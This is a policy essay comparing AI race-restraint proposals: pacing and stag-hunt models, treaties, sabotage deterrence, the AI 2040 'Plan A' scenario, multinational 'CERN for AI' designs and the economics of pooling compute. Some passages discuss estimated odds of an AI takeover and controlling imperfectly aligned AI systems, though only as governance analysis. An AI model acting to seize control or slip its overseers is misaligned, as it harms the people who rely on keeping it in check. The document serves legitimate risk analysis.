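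Pacing slows AI to the speed of safety research. With *g* = 0.5, capabilities take twice as long to reach a given level as they would in a race. If *g* were 0.8, they would take only 25% longer, and the cutoffs would fall to 1.2% and 2%. Better safety research thus shortens the delay and makes restraint easier to sustain. However, the model treats both *g* and the top speed as fixed, so nobody in it can raise *g* by sharing results or putting more people on the problem. It can therefore show that separate firms might hold back, but not what they would gain by pooling their research.

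An industry that wants to pace itself also needs to start early. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because a long wait would reduce growth and leave them exposed to the hazard throughout.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In an extended version of the model, new systems stay hidden for a fixed time before release, and only released systems earn profits or create danger. A firm that races in secret for *L* years gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. The longer this lag, the less the rival's threat to race forever after a breach deters cheating. Secrecy makes no difference when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, where the firms race anyway, or above the upper one, where they can pace at any lag. Between the cutoffs, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. With the figures above and a discount rate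 of 10%, the longest lag they can tolerate is about nine months when the hazard is 3.1% a year, but more than nine years when it is 4%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to reveal progress before release.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control would be very unstable around superintelligence because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting. This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, shows with a short calculation why that may be wrong.

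In this example, if neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control of it, that side gains 1 at the other's expense. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first. But whoever finishes first may lose control, and then both sides suffer doom, which counts as −9. One side's average payoffs are as follows.

| What the two sides do | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
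|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival holds back | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At 5%, building is better whether the rival holds back (0.50 versus 0) or builds (−0.45 versus −1.40), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is still better if the rival builds, but holding back is better if the rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. Katzke and Futerman call the same game a trust dilemma.

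The switch comes where building against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile. If winning is worth *w*, doom is a loss of *d* and the chance of doom is *q*, building alone has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*w* − *qd*. This is negative when *q* > *w*/(*w* + *d*), or 10% in the example. The threshold doesn't depend on how much a side fears losing, which answers the common worry that a country can't stop because defeat would be too awful.

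A stag hunt makes an agreement possible but not easy, because each side has to trust the other to hold back, and it needs more trust if losing would be worse. At a 20% chance of doom, a side should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were three times as bad, it would need to be 62% sure. It also needs much more trust near the switching point. At a 12% chance of doom, with the original payoffs, it would need to be 81% sure.

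The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. By their own estimates, they may be in a stag hunt, but only if they also think doom is about nine times as bad as winning is good. Someone who thinks the two are equally large would keep building until the chance of doom reached 50%. A commenter on the essay adds that people in power may see superintelligence as their chance to escape ageing and death. This is Bostrom's life-expectancy argument applied to a single ambitious person, and it could make winning look very valuable. The essay's author replied that government officials, at least, don't take life extension into account, though that may change.

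### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

The calculation above treats the rivals as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state lead and makes the result uncertain. Each state either races or pauses. A racer gains 0.15 on a scale of capability, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for both states.

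Let *s* = 0.85 be the safety level of a racer, σ the uncertainty, and ℓ the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)ℓ/(1 − *s*) − 1, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

It pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)ℓ/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The table gives the values of *C* that these formulas require. A value of 2 means the state considers catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

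| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level states, winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| State ahead by 0.2 (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | Always | 1.4 |
| State behind by 0.2 (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Restraint becomes easier if the winner gains less or if the result is harder to predict. A lead can make restraint easier or harder, depending on how much harm the states expect from a catastrophe. Suppose both put that harm at 2. If they are level, they can sustain a pause as long as they trust each other. But if one is ahead by 0.2, it will pause and the other will race to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If both states instead put the harm at 4, level states still need trust to sustain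 a pause. Unequal states will both pause without it, because the leader will pause whatever the other does and the laggard then does best by pausing too.

These results depend on how the model defines a pause. If both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, but more slowly and in perfect safety, which is closer to careful development than to a ban. A moratorium that might last forever would be worth less to states, so they would have to fear catastrophe more before agreeing to it. Roussel and colleagues also assume the 15% figure, basing it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

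Governments will act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. As evidence, they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so official concern can fall as well as rise.

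### A treaty that halts the frontier

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the strictest proposal. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the training of more capable general AI indefinitely, so the delay could last decades.

The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4, and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone who owns AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. If a state built dangerous AI anyway, the others could respond with sanctions and eventually sabotage or force.

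People could still benefit greatly from existing AI under the treaty. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. Goldstein and Salib's complaint that disarmament sacrifices AI's benefits is therefore overstated for the next decade or two. It is much more convincing for the decades after that, because people would go without the benefits that only more capable systems can provide.

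The main weakness is that a limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If researchers learn to build the same system with a tenth of the compute, a training run that used to break the limit becomes legal, or small enough to hide. Scher and colleagues respond with the research ban and limits that the coalition can lower. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a new idea, and a research ban would intrude on a lot of ordinary computer science. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

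### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, propose a form of restraint that requires no treaty. They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A rival could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks against data centres and power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

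The proposal sets no date for superintelligence. States may keep developing and selling AI as long as nobody seems to be making a dash for dominance, for example by having AI systems improve their successors with little human involvement. Almost all of AI's near-term benefits would remain available. In the payoff table, a state that builds while its rival holds back gets a reward of 0.50 at a 5% chance of doom. Sabotage reduces that reward. If a state loses 0.50 when its project is wrecked, building is no longer worthwhile once the rival can wreck it more than half the time.

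Sabotage might fail, or it might lead to war. The most serious problem is knowing when to strike. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay responding to a later plan with a similar threat, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. Evidence of a rush to build superintelligence would be more like the opinion of a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing. A government might strike too late, strike early on a false alarm, or use AI as an excuse for an attack it already wanted to make.

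Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reduce these risks by having states spell out in advance what they would do at each stage, locate data centres far from cities and accept inspections. These measures are reasonable, but with inspections and agreed warnings, deterrence starts to resemble a treaty. Deterrence also leaves the labs as separate and secretive as before, so it would not help safety researchers share what they learn.

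### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of how governments should handle superintelligence, under a recommended course called Plan A. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, AI would have automated AI research in 2030, with superintelligence to follow.

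The two governments halt all new training for a year while they find out where the world's AI chips are. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities that both sides raise together. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they stop raising the ceiling. Many of these systems work on alignment under heavy guard, and in 2040 a careful advance towards superintelligence begins. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

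Under Plan A, companies stay separate but must publish almost all their AI research. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo's reasons for this: safety research improves when everyone can see it, outsiders can spot dangerous practices, and the public can check what values a company puts into its models. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Openness should also weaken the urge to race, as immediate publication did in Gan's model.

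One of the main attractions of Goldstein and Salib's joint lab is that American and Chinese researchers would exchange ideas, but Plan A promises that exchange without a merger. A joint lab would have to add something else, perhaps shared compute or closer teamwork. Plan A also deliberately gives up some of the speed that openness could bring. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), it steers developers towards larger training runs and away from algorithmic breakthroughs, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm.

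The plan relies mostly on tracking chips for enforcement. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would go into licensed data centres that both countries can audit. Alexander reports that a secret project using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

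If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's new compute. In Hamamoto's version, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. Kokotajlo worries that the world will keep accumulating chips during a slowdown, so a race that restarted after several years could have 10 or even 100 times as much compute and go correspondingly faster. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides to roughly where they were before the deal. This arrangement is the best answer so far to Bostrom's worry that capabilities could jump when a pause ends, but it requires governments to put a growing part of their economies within reach of an enemy.

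Life would still change quickly under the slowdown. By 2032–33 the economy in the story is growing by about 85% a year, and governments have to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone lives on a dividend that the government funds from fees on compute and robots. Hamamoto notes that the growth figures come from the authors' own economic model and that the authors are uncertain about them. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan. If that is even roughly right, delaying superintelligence by ten years would sacrifice far less than ten years of progress, because expert-level AI would deliver many of the benefits people want from superintelligence.

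Alexander also explains why Plan A doesn't propose a longer delay. Arms-control deals tend to fall apart. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Any hidden project would keep working during the delay, and better chips and algorithms may eventually allow people to train dangerous AI on a university department's hardware. A longer delay also means a longer wait for AI that could help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. On this view, a nonproliferation equilibrium is temporary, and rivals must finish the safety work before it fails.

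### Is Plan A really a deal?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for making decisions. The plan gives a lot of detail on monitoring and destroying compute, but little on who decides what companies may do with it. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The essay objects that international agreements exist largely to replace this kind of contest with rules. Governments may refuse to make their economies vulnerable to each other if they don't know how they would settle disputes.

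One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author thought openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise everything else. That may be true, but it doesn't show that governments would sign. A joint lab would face similar disputes about what to build, and it would need someone with the authority to settle them.

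The essay also gives a reason to doubt that China would want the deal. China trails the United States by perhaps eight months in AI but leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and its leaders may not believe that a gap of a few months could ruin them. The reply accepts that this would weaken China's motive, but points out that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to agree. They may both be right, in which case the deal would have to be made at a time when each side is worried about the other.

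Surveillance is another serious objection to Plan A. If the whole economy runs on AI and governments can inspect most of the computing, they can read almost everything. Plan A would protect some users' privacy, but the essay argues that governments could easily drop that part and keep the rest. The plan's author answered that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI, and that Plan A could work with much more of the computing kept private. This is a fair defence of Plan A when compared with a race, but it is less convincing when compared with a treaty that stops the most advanced systems. The author conceded that an indefinite halt might be less frightening in this respect.

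Semafor's *View* welcomes the idea that safety and rapid growth can go together, but compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Plan A partly allows for this criticism, since it recommends the plan without expecting it to happen.

### How Plan A's authors rank the alternatives

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if governments attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reproduces his figures, along with the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening. The second column shows the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could seize control from people.

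| Plan | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
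| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The authors also describe Plan S, an indefinite halt, which resembles the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Lifland's comparison gives no figures for Plan S, but the authors consider Plan B significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S. Plan B is the closest of these to a merger. In one version, the president combines the leading American labs' researchers and compute into one project, while American agents sabotage China's. This shows how a merger on one side can worsen the contest with the other.

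Lifland is confident that Plan A beats Plans B, C and D, but he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and his colleagues differ on some of them. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, whereas Lifland's estimate implies a 28% chance of an AI takeover. The odds given in the interview for something like Plan A happening, 5–20%, were higher than Lifland's.

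Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that a little extra time makes a takeover much less likely. Moving from a race to domestic regulation adds only about six months but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 20 percentage points. Moving from regulation to Plan A adds another four and a half years and 27 points. The plans also differ in other ways, so not all of this improvement comes from the extra time. Still, the pattern agrees with Bostrom's guess that the first months of work on a new system are the most valuable. A country that couldn't get an international deal would therefore have good reason to slow down modestly by itself.

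Larsen, the scenario's lead author, acknowledges in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked through the competing proposals in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and calls for others to do so. Those proposals might have hidden problems that would make Plan A look better, or one of them, once well developed, might prove better than Plan A. Lifland did not score the option of a laboratory owned jointly by the United States and China.

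## What would a joint AI project look like?

People often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund and run together, but they also use the name for very different proposals. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind it and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison for a programme of huge data centres, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests a body that would arrange for researchers to access and test the leading companies' models. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a single facility for training all frontier models, meaning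 the most capable ones, with a separate agency to monitor compliance. Of these three proposals, only the last is a joint project, because shared data centres and testing bodies would leave rivals building frontier models separately.

Five more detailed designs differ almost as much. Goldstein and Salib would merge a top American lab with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, to form "OpenSeek". *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a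 "CERN for AI"*, would gradually merge the frontier work of many companies and countries. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution.

| Design | Members | Control | Source of compute | Outside developers | Intended speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeek | United States and China | Joint, with no voting rule | Both governments pay; they split inference compute roughly equally | May continue, but the lab must stay ahead | As fast as the frontier or faster |
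| MAGIC | Every country willing to join | Member states, under a treaty | Its own secure facility | May not build advanced AI | Slow, stopping if safety isn't proven |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States and eight allies, then others | US has 52% of votes; major decisions need two-thirds | Project data centres, half of them in the US | Members ban frontier training; other countries lose AI trade if they continue it | Reach AGI sooner, then slow down when necessary |
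| Merger of frontier efforts | A growing group of companies and countries, led by the US | Undecided, with wide public input | Participants pool their own and build more | May continue at first; a later ban is possible | Security and safety first, then faster |
| European CERN for AI | EU and nearby partners, plus Canada | Board of member states | About €25 billion of data centres | May continue | Reach the frontier one day |

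Joint AI projects fall into three types. A monopoly is the only body allowed to build frontier AI. A coalition brings leading developers together but has to compete with anyone outside it. An added competitor does not include the leading developers and tries to catch up with them.

### What happens to developers outside

MAGIC is the most complete monopoly. Its members would require cloud companies to refuse training runs above a set amount of compute. They would also track advanced chips and keep them from countries that didn't join. Work on narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans, could continue. With no legal competitor, MAGIC could take its time. It would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

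This amounts to a nonproliferation agreement that exempts one laboratory. If the ban held, it would remove most of the haste risk, so MAGIC could satisfy the "safer" half of the claim, but it isn't meant to satisfy the "faster" half. Hausenloy and colleagues expect a "safety tax", meaning that safer designs would reduce progress or capability. They also concede that centralising safety research could slow it down, because a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. As a compromise, they would accept a network of fewer than ten labs, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure. Still, advanced AI might arrive much sooner under MAGIC than under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which exempts no laboratory.

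The laboratory could also undermine the ban. MAGIC's scientists might find ways to get the same capability from smaller, easier-to-understand models. If those methods leaked, outsiders could use them to make the largest models far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

Intelsat for AGI would allow more work outside the project. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and inspectors would check that the training didn't teach the model to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and about 50 times analysts' estimate for GPT-4. Nonmember countries that kept to the limit would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that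 members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.

MacAskill suggests an even narrower monopoly in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. The project would control a training run only if it was very large and aimed at dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, designing chips or engineering pathogens. Companies could keep building large systems for forecasting, policy advice or negotiation, and governments could encourage them with subsidies and prizes. People would get many of AI's benefits, including tools that might help governments manage the risks, without waiting for the project.

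But someone would have to decide which systems can automate AI research. Coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, so a model built for ordinary programming might count as one. MacAskill replies that the law prohibits fraud without defining every form of it. He adds that only a handful of companies could afford the large training runs involved, so inspectors could watch each one closely. He acknowledges that users might retrain a permitted model to do something forbidden.

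A coalition without a monopoly has to stay ahead of its competitors. Brundage worries that if everyone in the merged project knew all its discoveries, a single leaker could help an outside project catch up, so he would test ways of dividing up the most valuable technical secrets. But OpenSeek is supposed to move quickly because its researchers exchange ideas freely. Dividing up the secrets would protect the project's lead, but it would also reduce the benefit of pooling ideas, which helps create that lead.

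### Whether the main rival is a member

OpenSeek is the only one of the five designs that requires both the United States and China from the start. It would train one base model and then adapt it into two versions, one suited to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split, roughly equally, the inference compute used to run finished models. Without this split, sharing the model would not achieve much, because a country with 10,000 times less compute could run only about a ten-thousandth as many copies.

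An equal split of compute would be a large concession by the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts AI compute in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States and 231,000 in China. To divide all of it equally, the United States would have to give up the equivalent of 424,000 chips, or 39% of its total. Dividing only the joint lab's compute would be a much smaller concession, but American companies would keep their advantage outside the lab, and China might not feel much safer. Goldstein and Salib don't choose between these versions or propose a way to settle a dispute over whether to train the next model.

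OpenSeek could reduce both haste and the fear of falling behind that might lead to war if the two governments trusted the arrangement, but they are far from that. In autumn 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but experts cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation.

MacAskill assumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder of Intelsat for AGI. His proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. China could join later by buying shares. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

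The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block one. These decisions include which values to train into a model, when to deploy it, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Voting rights would mean little if the United States could seize the finished AGI. Forethought's plan therefore gives every founding government access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. It also encrypts the weights and divides them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to cooperate to unlock a model. MacAskill suspects the United States might reject the switches. As an alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only those.

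These measures protect America's allies from the United States, but they do little to reassure China. MacAskill concedes that China is less likely to join his project than a global one run by the United Nations, and that its absence could lead to racing or conflict. If China stayed out, the project might gain a larger lead than any American company has today. That would give it more time for safety work, but by the reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap*, it would also give China more reason to attack. Offering China access to AI and a share of the profits might reduce this danger, though money is poor compensation for a country that fears military defeat.

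Brundage also wants the United States to lead, with close allies and countries in the chip supply chain joining early. He hopes China will eventually join and thinks the project can't put off that question for long. If China made enough of its own chips, it could become a serious competitor outside the project, and the members would have combined their efforts without ending the most dangerous race.

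### Which part of development to speed up

MacAskill says Intelsat for AGI would speed up AI development. It would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise take place. Governments could help by ordering chips years in advance and getting power plants and data centres built faster. This would put the project well ahead of its competitors and make companies want to work for it.

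Goldstein and Salib see rapid progress as one advantage of a joint lab. MacAskill sees it as a drawback, but writes that he "would gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, gives one reason. Once AI systems can do research, developers can put far more labour into safety than human researchers could alone, so extra time is more valuable after that point than before it. MacAskill thinks that even imperfectly aligned systems could help if they were only about as capable as people, because developers could control them or pay them. Bostrom recommends hurrying to AGI and then pausing for much the same reason.

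If this works, the project would reach AGI sooner but move more slowly through the dangerous period that follows. But the benefit depends on the members slowing down. The draft treaty doesn't list starting a training run among the major decisions, so the United States might be able to order one alone. A general policy on when to build larger models would need two-thirds of the votes, and it would have to be strict enough to stop a government that wanted to go ahead. Otherwise, the allies' main defence would be to shut down the data centres, which they might hesitate to do over a disagreement about testing.

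The project would also have to outspend private companies. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger would cost $10 trillion, which is why he wants the project to start soon. Abecassis and colleagues use much lower projections, in which the leading run costs $6.6 billion in 2028. A run ten times larger would then cost $66 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. MacAskill's plan looks much more practical if these projections are closer to the truth.

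MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up AI progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for building AGI sooner to gain more control over what follows.

Brundage would have companies and governments work on security and safety before accelerating AI development. They would begin by building secure chips and data centres, since otherwise thieves could steal whatever the project produced. They would then work together on safety, with companies testing each other's models, using large amounts of compute to automate safety research, and agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. After that, they would combine their compute, engineers and technical secrets to build much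 more capable AI.

He expects progress to speed up at this stage for three reasons. The project could move compute from safety research to capabilities. No frontier company has close to a majority of the relevant compute, so a merged project could train much larger models. And companies often seem surprised by one another's published results, which suggests each knows things the others don't. Once the project had a large lead, it could also slow down if safety work fell behind, for as long as outsiders allowed.

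This order is sensible, but Brundage's plan doesn't stop companies from racing during the first two stages. Security work could take years, and if a company reached AGI in the meantime, the merger would come too late to prevent the rush. His plan therefore depends on either slow progress or an agreement on pacing during the early stages. With such an agreement, the plan might become safer, and faster in its later stages, though not necessarily faster overall.

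### A new lab without a pause

The European plan, from the Centre for Future Generations, aims instead to make Europe richer, more secure and less dependent on foreign technology, and to make AI more trustworthy. The Centre estimates that the institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. Some programmes would fund work at universities and companies across Europe, while in-house teams would handle sensitive research and large models. At least a quarter of the institution's resources would go to foundational research, such as studying how models reach their answers.

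The institution wouldn't have to start at the frontier of AI, but it is meant to push that frontier forward eventually. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, an article by the same think tank, the International Centre for Future Generations, says the project could produce world-leading models and win a market share worth trillions of euros.

Abecassis and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose a similar partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China. It would try to reach the frontier, keep up with it and perhaps overtake it. The G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of only 79,000 H100s in October 2025, about a fourteenth of the American total, so the plan relies on better methods and selective bets as well as more chips. Abecassis and colleagues also want the partnership to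 attract talent, and they note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Both plans pool resources, but neither includes those of the leading developers. Critics of a "CERN for AI" object that, without a pause, such a project just adds another lab. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous. The European lab would hardly affect the race if it stayed far behind, but the closer it came to catching up, the less time the leader would have to spare for safety.

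A joint European project that only adds a competitor might therefore give Europeans an AI system they control years earlier than separate national labs could, but the leading developers would have no less reason to hurry.

A European lab could still have benefits. A quarter of its budget would provide €7.5–8.75 billion for safety research, and the resulting methods could help developers everywhere. MacAskill also lists a rival lab among the threats that allies could use to persuade the United States to share control, so an added competitor might eventually help create a coalition. But these benefits depend on how the leaders respond, and building the lab would not by itself make them slow down.

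A body that studied safety without building frontier models would not add another competitor. The one Chatham House describes could compare models from several companies, which no single lab can easily do. But it would need the companies' cooperation, and Chatham House questions how much their voluntary promises of access are worth without regulation. If better safety research makes pacing both faster and easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety institute could contribute to both safety and speed without a merger. This would work only if the companies waited for its findings and used them.

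## Would pooling researchers and computing power speed up progress?

OpenSeek, Intelsat for AGI and Brundage's merger all rely on a pooling gain above one, meaning that the joint project must get more research done than the leading developer would in a race. Nobody has measured the pooling gain for AI, but there are estimates of some of the quantities it depends on.

### What a merger adds

The most obvious benefit is a larger training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews how capabilities grow with compute. Its figures imply that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. If five equal labs pooled their compute for one run, they would gain about 10 points. A run ten times larger, the most MacAskill suggests, would gain 15. For comparison,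 Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

But a developer can train a larger model without a merger. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. It could have run fewer experiments and made its largest training run several times bigger, but it apparently thought the experiments were worth more.

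Pooled compute would also allow more experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how much faster progress would go if AI supplied plenty of research labour. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, and one described a backlog of tasks waiting for compute. A merger wouldn't necessarily shorten that backlog, because five equal labs would pool their researchers as well as their chips, leaving each researcher with the same amount of compute as before.

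Pooling would shorten the queue for computing power if the labs had been running the same experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same results with less compute. Small discoveries cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, medium-sized ones by 2, and rare large ones by 10. Companies usually keep these methods secret, so rivals probably rediscover many of them.

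Suppose each of five labs has one secret method worth a factor of 1.2. If the methods are different and work together, a merged lab would immediately have a factor of 2.5. If the labs have found the same method, sharing it adds nothing, but from then on only one team needs to look for the next one. So the more the labs' work overlaps, the more duplication a merger can avoid, but the fewer different ideas it brings together.

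### What it could lose

A merged project might try fewer approaches. Suppose five labs each try a different route to a breakthrough, and each route has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 83%. If a merged project backs only its two favourites, the chance falls to 51%. It could fund all five, but its managers would have to keep paying for work that many of their colleagues consider a mistake. The pooling gain doesn't include this loss because it is measured against the leading developer alone, whereas in a race any of the labs could find the route that works.

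Variety may matter even more as AI systems do more of the research. The economist Phil Trammell points out that copies of one model tend to share biases. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), he suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who disagreed, may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Five labs with their own models might preserve some useful disagreement that a project with one base model would lose.

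Large research efforts are also hard to divide up. A factory with twice the inputs can make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. As Trammell explains, researchers have to find separate tasks, learn from one another and fit their results together. Many experiments also have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a lab can run more experiments at once, but each one takes as long as before.

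Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the things that might slow a merged American project, and leaves open whether the extra compute would outweigh them. Security rules like Brundage's could slow the project further. Its researchers might even learn less from each other than rivals now learn from published papers, finished products and one another's former employees.

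### A simple research function

These gains and losses can be put into a simple formula:

research output = *e* × *K*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *K* is compute as a multiple of one lab's, *a* is how strongly output responds to compute, and *e* is organisational efficiency. A single lab has *K* = 1 and *e* = 1, so its output is 1. If five equal labs merge and lose 20% of their efficiency, the pooling gain is 0.8 × 5<sup>*a*</sup>.

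With *a* = 0.3, the gain is 1.30, so the merged lab does 30% more research than one lab did. With *a* = 0.1, the gain is 0.94, so the merged lab does 6% less research despite having five times the compute. It matches a single lab at *a* = 0.14. These numbers are illustrations, and the 20% loss is a guess. With *a* = 0.3, the merged lab could lose up to 38% of its efficiency before it fell behind a single lab, but with *a* = 0.1 it could lose only 15%.

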